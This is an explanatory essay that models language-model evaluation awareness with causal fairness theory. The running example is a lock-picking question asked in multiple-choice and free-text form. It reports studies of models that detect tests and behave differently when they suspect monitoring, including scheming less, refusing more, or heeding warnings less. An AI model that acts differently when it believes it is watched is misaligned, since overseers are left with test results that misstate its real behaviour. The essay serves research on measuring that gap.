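# Path-specific counterfactual fairness as a model for cues that are both task features and signs of being tested

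## What is the problem with a cue that both defines a task and suggests a test?

Path-specific counterfactual fairness is a standard for automated decisions that comes from research on discrimination. An applicant's sex, for example, can affect a decision through several causal routes, some of which people accept and others they reject. A decision meets the standard if it would have been the same had the applicant's sex differed along the rejected routes only. The standard may also fit a problem in testing language models. The layout of a prompt indicates what kind of answer the model should give, and it can also indicate that the prompt is a test. Nobody seems to have trained or audited a language model under exactly this standard, so applying it to them is an argument by analogy, but researchers have documented the underlying problem at length.

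A model might be asked, "Besides a pick, what tool do you need to open a pin-tumbler lock without its key?" The question is borderline because hobbyists and locked-out tenants ask it, but a burglar might too. If it is typed as free text, the model might write two or three sentences about the tension wrench and how it turns the cylinder. If it comes with four options, A to D, including the tension wrench, the model replies with a single letter. Everyone would accept that change, because the format calls for a letter. But suppose that over many tries the model also refuses more often in this format, because four lettered options under a slightly shady question look like a safety test item and the model treats them as a sign that it is being graded. The tester would then record a higher refusal rate than a hobbyist would encounter at home.

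### Evaluation awareness

Researchers call a model's ability to tell test prompts from real use *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, distinguish this ability from a model's propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. A model could have much of the ability but little of the propensity. They showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper bound on how well a model would detect tests unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test.

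Multiple-choice layout is one sign models use to guess that a prompt is a test, though perhaps less as they grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small open models classify prompts as test or real use and explain their reasoning. In the models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking inputs made up over 90% of the reasoning. Near 12 billion parameters, the share fell to about 60%, as the models began to recall known benchmarks and reason about the purpose of the prompt. The models' stated reasons may differ from their real ones, and all six models are far smaller than leading commercial systems.

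A model's guess that it is being tested can also be wrong. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study by Needham and colleagues in which all nine models guessed "test" too often. If a student pastes in a homework question with its four answer options, the model may treat her as an examiner even though she is a real user.

Developers and regulators use test results to decide whether a model is fit for release, and they assume that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a worked example of how this assumption can fail. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If test-like conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though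 the test seemed to support it.

More testing of the same sort won't expose the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half the time everywhere. Over an equal mix of contexts, both show it half the time on average. Telling them apart requires comparing their behaviour between the two kinds of context.

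Some models, but not all, behave better when they notice a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes the document that Anthropic, Claude's developer, published with that model. After recognising a test, Sonnet 4.5 "would generally behave unusually well". Anthropic suspects that noticing the test brings the model's ethical principles to the fore, and that the model isn't trying to fool anybody. Even so, the test becomes a less accurate measure of how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

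Models can also be less cautious in tests than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real programming sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Success seems to have depended heavily on what the models thought was being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed the true aim, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions, presumably because a model on guard against planted text also discounts warnings. The tests only approximately matched the real sessions. Still, greater caution under test is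 only one form the problem takes.

Researchers disagree about how often awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1 percent in only five of twenty-five models, and by Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness a model puts into words has limited effect on what it does. However, Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten models answered everyday dilemmas with two options each. Telling the models that someone might monitor their answers, rather than that nobody would, changed their rule-following by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model. Every dilemma had two options in both conditions, so layout can't explain the difference. But a direct statement about monitoring is a much more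 explicit cue than four lettered options.

### Why a blanket rule about layout fails

Requiring that layout make no difference would, taken literally, force the model to write a paragraph when a multiple-choice prompt asks for a letter, or to send only a letter to somebody who wanted an explanation. Restricting the requirement to refusals only partly solves the problem. A letter reveals less than a set of instructions, so a sensible model might refuse the multiple-choice version of the lock question *less* often than the free-form one. The rule would count that adjustment as a fault, and training on the rule would remove it.

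The opposite policy is to accept any difference in behavior that comes with a difference in layout. A developer whose model refuses more in the test can then reply that a multiple-choice item is a different task. That reply is sometimes right. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. That gap can be explained without supposing that the models suspected a test. But most tests differ from ordinary use in some feature of layout, so a developer could nearly always give this reply, and it would excuse a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested as well as one that is just following instructions.

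Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap in behaviour between test-like and ordinary contexts the evaluation differential. They deliberately define it without regard to mechanism, so it can't be used to tell whether behaviour changed because of the task or because of suspicion of being tested.

### Causes, routes and the basic graph

To separate the two, we need to describe the paths from cause to effect, which we can do with the theory of causation. Six variables are enough to model the lock example.

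- **Format (F)** is the layout of the prompt, with F=1 for multiple-choice and F=0 for free-form.
- **Task demands (T)** are what the prompt asks for as the model reads it, such as one letter chosen from four options.
- **Test belief (B)** is the model's inference, stated or not, that it is under test or observation.
- **Behaviour (Y)** is the output property that the tester measures. Here Y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers, so the average of Y over many tries is the refusal rate.
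- **Actual setting (E)** is whether the prompt really comes from a test or from use.
- **Content (Q)** is what the question is about.

A *causal graph* draws an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. E points to F because test writers like the multiple-choice format. F affects Y along two paths: F→T→Y, where the layout sets the task and the task shapes the answer, and F→B→Y, where the layout makes the model suspect a test and that suspicion shapes the answer. T and B are *mediators*, variables that carry an effect from a cause to an outcome. Q points to B because a question about locks looks more like a safety test than a question about soup does. Q also points to Y because the model is more likely to refuse the question about locks, whether or not it suspects a test.

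The missing arrows are also assumptions. The graph has no arrow directly from E to Y, which is reasonable because the prompt is the model's only information about who sent it. Leaving out an arrow from T to B is less safe, because a model could well infer that it is being tested from the demand for a single letter.

A *structural causal model* turns the drawing into equations, one for each variable that has causes in the graph:

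$$F = f_F(E, U_F)$$
$$T = f_T(F, U_T)$$
$$B = f_B(F, Q, U_B)$$
$$Y = f_Y(T, B, Q, U_Y)$$

Each function $f$ is the rule that sets a variable's value from its causes. The $U$ terms are independent noise, which for a language model includes the randomness in how it picks words. Nobody knows these functions for a real model, but writing them down lets us say precisely how changing one variable would affect the others.

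*Observation* means recording the values that occur naturally. Someone might search a company's logs and find that multiple-choice prompts get more refusals. But most of those prompts may come from safety tests, which ask about more dangerous things, so the content could be causing the refusals. An *intervention* sets a variable directly and changes only that variable and whatever it affects. A tester writes the same question with and without the multiple-choice layout and sends both versions. In the equations, this replaces the rule for F with a fixed value, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(F=1), and cuts the arrow from E to F.

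The same caution applies to the belief B. Because the question Q affects both B and Y, a model that voices suspicion and then refuses may have done both because of the question. Hsu and Arnesen's split between 61.3% and 22.8% could have the same explanation, since a scenario that looks very much like an attack could produce both the wrong guess and the failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company's experiments suggest the guess can help explain the gap between test and use, which is stronger support than the split alone.

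A *counterfactual* concerns one case that has already happened. For example, the model refused the lock question when it came with four options, and we want to know whether it would have refused the same question as free text. To answer this in a structural causal model, we keep the question and the noise terms from that case, change F from 1 to 0, and recompute T, B and Y. Rerunning the prompt as free text draws new noise each time, so it gives a refusal rate but doesn't show what the model would have answered in that case.

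The *total effect* of the layout is the whole change in behaviour when a tester switches it, by every route together. For a fixed question it is

$$\text{TE} = P(Y=1 \mid do(F=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid do(F=0)).$$

A tester can estimate the total effect by sending both versions many times and subtracting one refusal rate from the other, but this doesn't isolate the effect of suspecting a test. If the lighter task makes the model refuse less and the suspicion of a test makes it refuse more, the two effects can cancel, leaving a total effect of zero even though the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. A large total effect, meanwhile, might come entirely through the task.

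The direction of a change in behavior also doesn't show which path caused it. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 open models, with and without an added line of framing. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the added line said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both drops appear when a language model judges the answers but nearly vanish under a simple keyword count. Because the line saying the situation was real reduced compliance even more than the line about a grader, extra caution after a cue is weak evidence that the model suspects a test.

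The proposal borrowed from fairness research restricts the paths by which a cue can affect behaviour. A change of layout is allowed to alter a model's behaviour by changing what the task demands (T), but not by changing the model's belief that it is under test (B). In fairness researchers' terms, T would be a *resolving variable*, whose influence they accept, and B a *proxy variable*, which should not affect the decision.

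## How does fairness research separate permitted from forbidden influence?

The classic case of a partly acceptable influence is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that this apparent bias against women arose because women more often applied to the most selective departments, while each department admitted men and women at roughly the same rate. Suppose one department admits 60% of both men and women, and another admits 20% of both. If 80% of the men and 30% of the women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 52% of the men and 32% of the women, even though neither department favours men.

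These admissions would fail demographic parity, which requires equal rates for both groups. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, class it as an associative notion of fairness because it refers only to correlations. Causal notions refer to how the protected attribute produces the decision. Sex (A) can affect the decision (Y) through the choice of department (D), written A→D→Y, or by directly influencing the admissions committee (A→Y). Many analysts accept the first path because applicants choose their own departments, though the researchers who first analysed the figures thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields.

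### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, offer two ways of labelling such a graph. Under the first, a decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some chain of arrows runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable, such as the choice of department. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because it treats every path as suspect until a resolving variable excuses it. At Berkeley, department choice excuses the path that runs through it, but nothing would excuse a direct arrow from sex to the decision. (Statistics on who got in can't generally reveal whether such a path exists, as they also prove.)

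The benevolent viewpoint instead permits every path except those that pass through a proxy, such as an applicant's first name. A decision shows *potential proxy discrimination* if a path from the attribute to the decision passes through a proxy. The two viewpoints differ on variables that nobody has labelled. If sex affects which hobbies applicants mention, and the hobbies influence the committee, the sceptic rejects that path and the benevolent observer permits it.

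Proxies have a practical advantage too. It is hard to say what it would mean to change somebody's sex or race and leave the rest of the person alone, whereas an experimenter can easily change the name on a form. Kilbertus and colleagues build their main definition on this kind of intervention. Writing R for the decision and P for the proxy, they find no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′,

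$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')).$$

One criterion requires that the distribution of decisions stay the same whatever value the proxy is set to. This is weaker than requiring that no path run through the proxy, because the effects of two paths can cancel out.

Kilbertus and colleagues show how to arrange such a cancellation in a small linear model. For illustration, suppose that a firm scores job applicants. Sex (A) influences how feminine an applicant's first name is (P). The name influences years of work experience (X), because earlier employers screened people by name, and sex also influences experience in other ways. The firm's score R is a weighted sum of name and experience:

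$$R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X, \qquad X = \beta P + \alpha_X A + N_X, \qquad P = \alpha_P A + N_P$$

The N terms are noise, α and β are facts about the world, and the firm chooses the two weights λ. It might try to be fair by ignoring the name, which means setting λ_P to zero. That fails, because the name still reaches the score through experience. To find weights that work, we set P to a fixed value p, which cuts the arrow from A to P, and substitute the equation for X into the one for R:

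$$R = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X \beta)\,p + \lambda_X(\alpha_X A + N_X)$$

Only the first term contains p, and it vanishes when

$$\lambda_P = -\lambda_X \beta.$$

The score then becomes λ_X(X − βP), which is experience with the name's contribution taken out. If each extra point of femininity in a name reduces experience by half a year (β = −0.5), and the firm gives 2 points per year of experience, an applicant whose name is one point more feminine loses 1 point. To neutralise the name's effect, the firm has to include the name in the score with a weight of +1, which restores that point.

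Sex still affects this score through α_X, which the benevolent viewpoint permits. The firm also needs the true causal value of β, which it can't get by comparing the experience of people with different names, because sex influences both name and experience.

The sceptic's standard is harder to enforce in this way. If a resolving variable that also affects experience, such as the applicant's occupation, replaces the name, the firm wants to remove the direct effect of sex on experience and keep the effect that comes through occupation. If the scoring rule doesn't take sex as an input, the obvious remedy is to give experience no weight, which also removes the permitted influence of occupation on experience. If sex is an input, the firm can give it a weight of −λ_X α_X to cancel only the direct effect.

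### Counterfactual fairness and its limits

An average over many people can hide opposite effects on individuals. Loftus and colleagues describe a population in which half the people would get a yes if they belonged to group 1 and a no if they belonged to group 0, and the other half would get the reverse. The share of yeses is the same whether everyone's group is set to 1 or to 0, so the decisions pass a standard that compares interventions, even though changing group would reverse every person's decision.

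Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore define fairness for the individual. With X now standing for everything else we observe about a person, and U for the unobserved background factors, a decision Y is counterfactually fair if

$$P(Y_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

for every possible decision y and every value a′ of the attribute. Both sides concern the same person, whose observed features tell us something about U. The right-hand side is the counterfactual in which that person's attribute is a′.

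One of their examples is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by colour alone overcharges these drivers without ever using their race. In a linear model, the insurer can correct this by adding race to the formula, because it can then estimate how much of the preference for red comes from aggression. As in the case of the applicant's name, the correction relies on the sensitive information to remove that information's effect.

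The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to decide using only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. At Berkeley, this would rule out using the department. A woman turned down by a small, crowded department might have applied to a larger one and got in had she been a man. Her rejection would then be counterfactually unfair, even if the committee never knew her sex and turned away men just as often. To comply, the university would have to make admission independent of the competition for places in each department. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that a version restricted to particular paths is sometimes preferable.

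### Path-specific counterfactual fairness

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, supply such a version. For the Berkeley graph, their condition as Loftus and colleagues formalise it reduces to

$$P(Y(a', D(a)) = y \mid D=d, A=a) = P(Y(a, D(a)) = y \mid D=d, A=a).$$

The expression Y(a′, D(a)) is a *nested counterfactual*, one hypothetical inside another. For the rejected woman, it is the decision the committee would have made if she had been a man applying to the department she chose. If she would still have been rejected, the actual decision was fair to her. No real applicant is male along one path and female along another, so we cannot observe this quantity directly and need a causal model to calculate it.

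Averaging over people gives the path-specific effect. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines it, for a set of forbidden paths ρ, as

$$\Delta^{\rho} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,0;\rho) - Y(0)],$$

which is the expected outcome when the attribute is 1 along the paths in ρ and 0 along all others, minus the expected outcome when it is 0 everywhere. If ρ contains every path, this is just the total effect.

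Chiappa and Gillam work the effect out for a linear model with several overlapping paths. We can read it as a lender's risk score. Let A be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, C be age, M be years out of work, L be the size of the loan requested in thousands of dollars, and Y be the score, where higher means riskier:

$$M = \theta^m + \theta^m_a A + \theta^m_c C + \epsilon_m$$
$$L = \theta^l + \theta^l_a A + \theta^l_c C + \theta^l_m M + \epsilon_l$$
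$$Y = \theta^y + \theta^y_a A + \theta^y_c C + \theta^y_m M + \theta^y_l L + \epsilon_y$$

Each θ with a subscript is the strength of one arrow. The subscript is the cause and the superscript is the variable it affects, so θ_a^m is the effect of sex on years out of work. Suppose we object to the direct effect of sex on the score and to any effect through years out of work, but accept that women and men may choose loans of different sizes. Then the forbidden paths are A→Y, A→M→Y and A→M→L→Y, and the only permitted path is A→L→Y.

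The nested counterfactual for the forbidden paths is Y_a(M(a), L(a′, M(a))), with a for a woman and a′ for a man. We put "woman" into the equations for Y and M and "man" into the equation for L, but we feed L the years out of work that the woman would have. Subtracting the outcome for a man along every path leaves one term for each forbidden path:

$$\text{PSE} = \theta^y_a + \theta^m_a\,\theta^y_m + \theta^m_a\,\theta^l_m\,\theta^y_l.$$

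To take made-up numbers, let being a woman add 1 point to the score directly and 2 years out of work. Each year out adds 0.5 points directly and 0.25 thousand dollars to the loan requested, and each thousand dollars adds 1 point. The forbidden effect is

$$1 + (2 \times 0.5) + (2 \times 0.25 \times 1) = 2.5.$$

Suppose women also choose loans that are 0.5 thousand dollars smaller, for reasons unrelated to time out of work. This permitted effect lowers their score by 0.5 points, so the total effect of sex is 2.0, which understates the forbidden effect. Women's years out of work lead them to request loans that are larger by the same amount (2 × 0.25 = 0.5), so the two differences in loan size cancel. An auditor who compared average loan sizes would find no difference between the sexes, although half a point of the forbidden effect passes through loan size.

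The sum is this simple because the model is linear. In other models, the paths can interact. If a permitted and a forbidden path start out the same and then split at a later variable, called a recanting witness, the data may not determine the path-specific effect.

### Three ways to remove the forbidden effect

Two women of the same age, Ana and Beth, apply for loans. Ana has been out of work for 5 years and asks for 10 thousand dollars. Beth has been out of work for 1 year and asks for 9 thousand. The table gives their scores with no restriction and under three ways of removing the forbidden effect. The scores omit the constant and the age term, so only the difference between the two women's scores matters.

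| Method | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Constrain the effect during fitting | same as Beth | same as Ana |
| Cancel the proxy | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Correct the affected variables | 11.0 | 8.0 |

Both applicants are women, so in this model their sex can't explain any of the gap between them. A method that closes the gap discards information that has nothing to do with sex.

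In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser choose the model's parameters to fit the data as well as possible while keeping the path-specific effect close to zero. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) describes the result as a "fair world", the closest distribution to the real one in which the forbidden effects are zero. New applicants, however, come from the real world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) recounts that Nabi and Shpitser recognised this as a key difficulty and proposed mapping each new case into the fair world before making a prediction. In the lender's model, that means averaging over years out of work and loan size, since both carry some of the forbidden influence. The lender must therefore ignore Ana's and Beth's actual values for both and give all women of the same age the same score.

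To cancel the proxy, the lender applies Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure to years out of work. It drops the direct term for sex and changes the weight on years out of work from 0.5 to −0.25, which exactly offsets the effect of those years on loan size. Ana's score becomes 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 8.75, and Beth's becomes 9 − 0.25 × 1 = 8.75. Loan size still counts, but Ana's four extra years out of work don't change her score, whatever caused them.

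Chiappa and Gillam regard cancelling as a needless waste of information, but that depends on what the lender objects to. If the lender thinks that time out of work shouldn't count against anybody, cancelling its influence is right. Cancelling wastes information only if the lender objects just to the part of that time that comes from the applicant's sex. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition forbids any influence by the proxy, whatever caused the proxy, whereas Chiappa and Gillam's forbids influence by the protected attribute through the proxy. The same choice arises for a language model, whose suspicion that it is being tested can come from the question as well as from the layout.

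Chiappa and Gillam's own method corrects the affected variables. It estimates the individual's noise terms, which capture whatever the model's equations don't explain about her, and then recomputes her variables with the attribute set to its baseline along the forbidden arrows. Ana's 5 years out of work become 3, because being a woman accounts for 2 of them. Her loan falls from 10 thousand to 9.5 thousand, because those 2 years had added 0.5 thousand. With the direct term gone, her score is 0.5 × 3 + 9.5 = 11.0, 2.5 less than before. Beth's score also falls by 2.5, so the gap between them doesn't change.

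The correction discards the least, but it relies heavily on the equations. If sex and age interact in a way that the model omits, the estimated noise absorbs the interaction and carries information about sex back into the corrected values. Chiappa and Gillam deal with this by adding hidden variables to the model and penalising any difference in their distribution between men and women during training. Loftus and colleagues also question in what sense the result is the best fair prediction when a method fits a predictor first and subtracts the unfair effect afterwards.

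To create a test with a known answer, Chiappa and Gillam took data on 4,526 Berkeley applicants and altered the admission decisions to favour men directly. In the altered data, department alone predicted admission correctly 67.9% of the time, and adding sex raised this to 71.6%. A method that removed only the direct effect of sex should therefore be right about 67.9% of the time, and theirs was right 67.1% of the time.

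They also predicted which of 48,842 people in a standard dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, treating the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. They report that constraining the unfair effect during fitting reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Their correction reached about 80% after 8,000 training steps but fell to 74% by 20,000 steps, no better than a dummy classifier. Accuracy is misleading here because the recorded incomes already contain the unfair effect, so a model that keeps some of it will predict them better. The method's highest accuracy, 81.7%, came at 5,000 steps, before the penalty on the hidden variables had taken effect. The Berkeley result is better evidence because the correct score was known in advance.

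All three methods also require assuming a causal graph. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that a classifier that is fair under the assumed graph will be unfair in practice if the graph is wrong, for instance because an unmeasured factor influences two of its variables. He develops tools for calculating how unfair the classifier becomes as the world departs from the assumptions.

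### Capacity and use

A variable may be able to stand in for a protected attribute without doing so. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a proxy's *capacity*, how accurately one could recreate the attribute from it, from its *use*, whether its value helps to produce the decision. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of face recognition. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a photograph, but a system trained on photographs doesn't necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish a language model's ability to recognise tests from its propensity to act on that recognition. A model that can tell tests from real use has the capacity for the forbidden path, but that alone doesn't show that its refusals depend on that path.

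Nearly every interesting variable has the capacity to be a proxy for race, since nearly all correlate with race at least weakly. Even a variable that has this capacity and also affects the decision may not be acting as a proxy. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the variant that causes sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, and a doctor predicting the disease will use it, but it would be odd to say that the doctor is using it as a proxy for race, because the test predicts the disease by detecting its cause.

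Tschantz also questions whether the attribute must cause the proxy, as Kilbertus and colleagues' definition requires. An employer who wants workers with low healthcare costs might favour applicants willing to gather shopping carts. Neither the willingness nor the low costs cause the other, but the willingness still works as a proxy because good health causes both.

An auditor can test whether a model uses a proxy by changing the proxy while holding the model's other inputs fixed, or by changing it and letting the other inputs respond. The two tests can give different results. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that ranks applicants for a programming job mainly by years of experience and gives almost no weight to their field of study. If experience is held fixed, changing an applicant's field of study barely affects the ranking. But computer science students start programming earlier, so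 if experience can respond, field of study matters a good deal. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination uses the second test, so it could cover this case.

The tests disagree in the opposite direction when effects cancel out. In another of Tschantz's examples, a score is the sum of a proxy and a second input that always equals minus the proxy. Changing only the proxy changes the score, so the first test detects use of the proxy. If the second input can change in response, the score stays at zero, and there is no discrimination by Kilbertus and colleagues' definition.

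## How does the fairness model apply to a multiple-choice layout?

In the admissions analogy, the layout (F) corresponds to the applicant's sex and the refusal (Y) to the committee's decision. The layout is allowed to influence the refusal through the task demands (T), which correspond to the department, but not through test belief (B), which corresponds to the first name.

### Which variable should carry the label?

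The simplest approach, labelling the layout (F) itself, can't separate its effect through the task from its effect through the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In Kilbertus and colleagues' scheme, a labelled variable must lie downstream of the protected attribute, so we would treat the actual setting (E) as the attribute. That fits the tester's aim, which is for the model to behave the same in tests and in real use. E affects the refusal (Y) along two paths, E→F→T→Y and E→F→B→Y, where B is the model's suspicion. The paths divide only after F, so any label on F applies to both. If we call F a resolving variable, the sceptic excuses both paths, including the one through suspicion. The benevolent observer rejects both if we call F a proxy, which means faulting a model for answering a multiple-choice question with a letter.

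We can instead start from F and label T as a resolving variable and B as a proxy. This works in the basic graph, where both viewpoints permit the path F→T→Y and reject F→B→Y.

The sceptic and the benevolent observer stop agreeing if T also affects B. The model might infer from the demand for a single letter that it is being tested, because someone locked out of their house seldom wants a one-letter answer. The path is then F→T→B→Y, which contains both labelled variables. Kilbertus and colleagues count a path as blocked if it contains a labelled variable, whatever else is on it. The sceptic therefore excuses the path because it contains T, while the benevolent observer forbids it because it contains B.

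The same clash occurs on F→B→T→Y, where the model reads the task differently because it suspects a test. For example, it might read the lock question as a test of whether it can recognise a burglar. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence for this path. It reports earlier analyses in which signs of evaluation changed refusal rates, answer length and how closely models kept to the requested structure. A model might keep more closely to the structure because it understood the task differently, or just because it was more careful.

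A model that reasons at length could infer from the task that it is being tested, then reread the task in that light. These causal graphs can't contain loops, so we would need separate variables for the first and second readings. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) assume that researchers know which mediator comes first. Their method doesn't cover cases where the order is in doubt, as it usually is with language models.

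Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path separately, but they call this tedious. It is easy here because there are so few paths. F→T→Y is permitted, and any path through B is forbidden. Whenever suspicion changes the refusals, the test result misleads the tester, regardless of what raised the suspicion.

Loftus and colleagues treat a similar graph differently. They extend the Berkeley example so that an applicant's department also affects her funding, which in turn affects admission. They forbid the path from sex to funding to decision but allow the path from sex to department to funding to decision. This makes sense if an applicant's free choice of department excuses everything that follows from it. The demand for a single letter doesn't excuse everything that follows from it, because it justifies a one-letter answer but not behaving differently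 for an examiner.

Chiappa and Gillam remark that some arrows carry unfairness only because an earlier arrow does, and we can apply this to the path F→B→T→Y. The arrow from T to Y is not a problem in itself, and cutting it would stop the model from following instructions. Instead, we work out how the model would have read the task if the layout hadn't changed its belief about being tested.

### The criterion

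Let B(f) be the belief the model forms when it sees layout f, and let Y(f, b) be its behaviour when the layout is f and the belief is b. The criterion is that for every question q, every outcome y and any two layouts f and f′,

$$P(Y(f, B(f)) = y \mid Q=q) = P(Y(f, B(f')) = y \mid Q=q).$$

The left-hand side is the model's ordinary behaviour. The right-hand side is its behaviour when it still sees layout f but has the belief it would have formed under f′. For the lock question, this means giving the model the four options and whatever suspicion it would have had about the free-text version.

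*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a general recipe for such quantities. We keep the question and the noise terms fixed, set F to 0 and compute the belief B. Then we set F to 1 and compute T and Y, but use the stored belief wherever B appears in their equations. This blocks all the paths through B, including the two that also go through T.

The criterion requires the same distribution of behaviour, which is weaker than requiring the same behaviour every time. Kusner and colleagues consider the stricter version for fairness and prefer the weaker one, partly because a decision can have its own source of randomness. A language model's decisions usually have one. If a model refuses a question 39% of the time, two independent runs of the same prompt will agree only about 52% of the time (0.39² + 0.61²). This model would fail the stricter version even if the layout had no effect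 on it.

A model can also meet the criterion and still behave badly. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) points out that a college could satisfy path-specific fairness by admitting applicants at random. A model that refused a random fifth of all requests would also meet the criterion.

### A worked example

Suppose the probability that the model refuses the lock question is

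$$P(Y=1) = 0.10 + 0.05\,T + 0.30\,B.$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model has a baseline refusal rate of 10%. Being asked for a single letter (T=1) adds 5 percentage points, perhaps because a letter leaves no room for a word of caution. Whether a tester should accept that reason is a separate question. Suspecting a test (B=1) adds 30 percentage points. The layout determines the task, so T=F. The model suspects a test in 80% of multiple-choice runs and 20% of free-form runs.

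The refusal rates are then

$$\text{multiple-choice: } 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.8 = 0.39$$
$$\text{free-form: } 0.10 + 0 + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.16$$

and the total effect of the layout is 0.23. To split it, we need the refusal rate for the multiple-choice layout with the free-form belief:

$$Y(1, B(0)): \quad 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.21$$

Here and below, Y(f, B(f′)) is the refusal rate. It rises from 0.16 to 0.21 when only the task changes, so the task accounts for 0.05. It then rises from 0.21 to 0.39 when only the belief changes, so the belief accounts for the other 0.18. The model violates the criterion because its multiple-choice refusal rate depends on its belief.

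If we leave the free-form behaviour unchanged, the permitted multiple-choice rate is 0.21. A rule that layout must make no difference would lower the multiple-choice rate to 0.16, removing the 5 percentage points that come from the task as well as the 18 that come from suspicion.

But the criterion alone doesn't single out 0.21. A developer could instead make the model as suspicious of free-form prompts as it is of multiple-choice ones. The model would then refuse 34% of the free-form prompts and 39% of the multiple-choice ones, and it would satisfy the criterion because the layout would no longer affect its belief. To choose between the two repairs, we need a baseline, as Chiappa and Gillam's correction does. The free-form layout is the natural baseline because the test is meant to predict what ordinary users will encounter, and they mostly type free text.

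### When task and belief interact

In the example so far, suspicion adds the same 30 points whatever the task. But a suspicious model might find it especially easy to refuse when the alternative is a bare letter. We can represent this with an extra term:

$$P(Y=1) = 0.10 + 0.05\,T + 0.30\,B + 0.10\,TB$$

The free-form rate is still 0.16, but the multiple-choice rate rises to 0.47, so the total effect is 0.31. Now the share that goes through belief depends on which task we hold fixed while we change the belief:

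$$\text{free-form task: } Y(0,B(1)) - Y(0,B(0)) = 0.34 - 0.16 = 0.18$$
$$\text{multiple-choice task: } Y(1,B(1)) - Y(1,B(0)) = 0.47 - 0.23 = 0.24$$

The task's share is the rest of the 0.31, or 0.13 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives the general form of both splits, each of which adds up to the total. The splits differ by 0.06, which is the interaction of 0.10 multiplied by the 0.6 increase in suspicion. Daniel and colleagues call this amount a mediated interaction and consider the choice of where to count it somewhat arbitrary in many settings.

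The choice is less arbitrary for this problem. A tester who has measured a multiple-choice refusal rate of 0.47 wants to know how much of it comes from the extra suspicion that the layout raised. The answer is 0.24, because the rate would be 0.23 without that suspicion. Someone planning to make ordinary chats look more like tests would want the other figure, 0.18.

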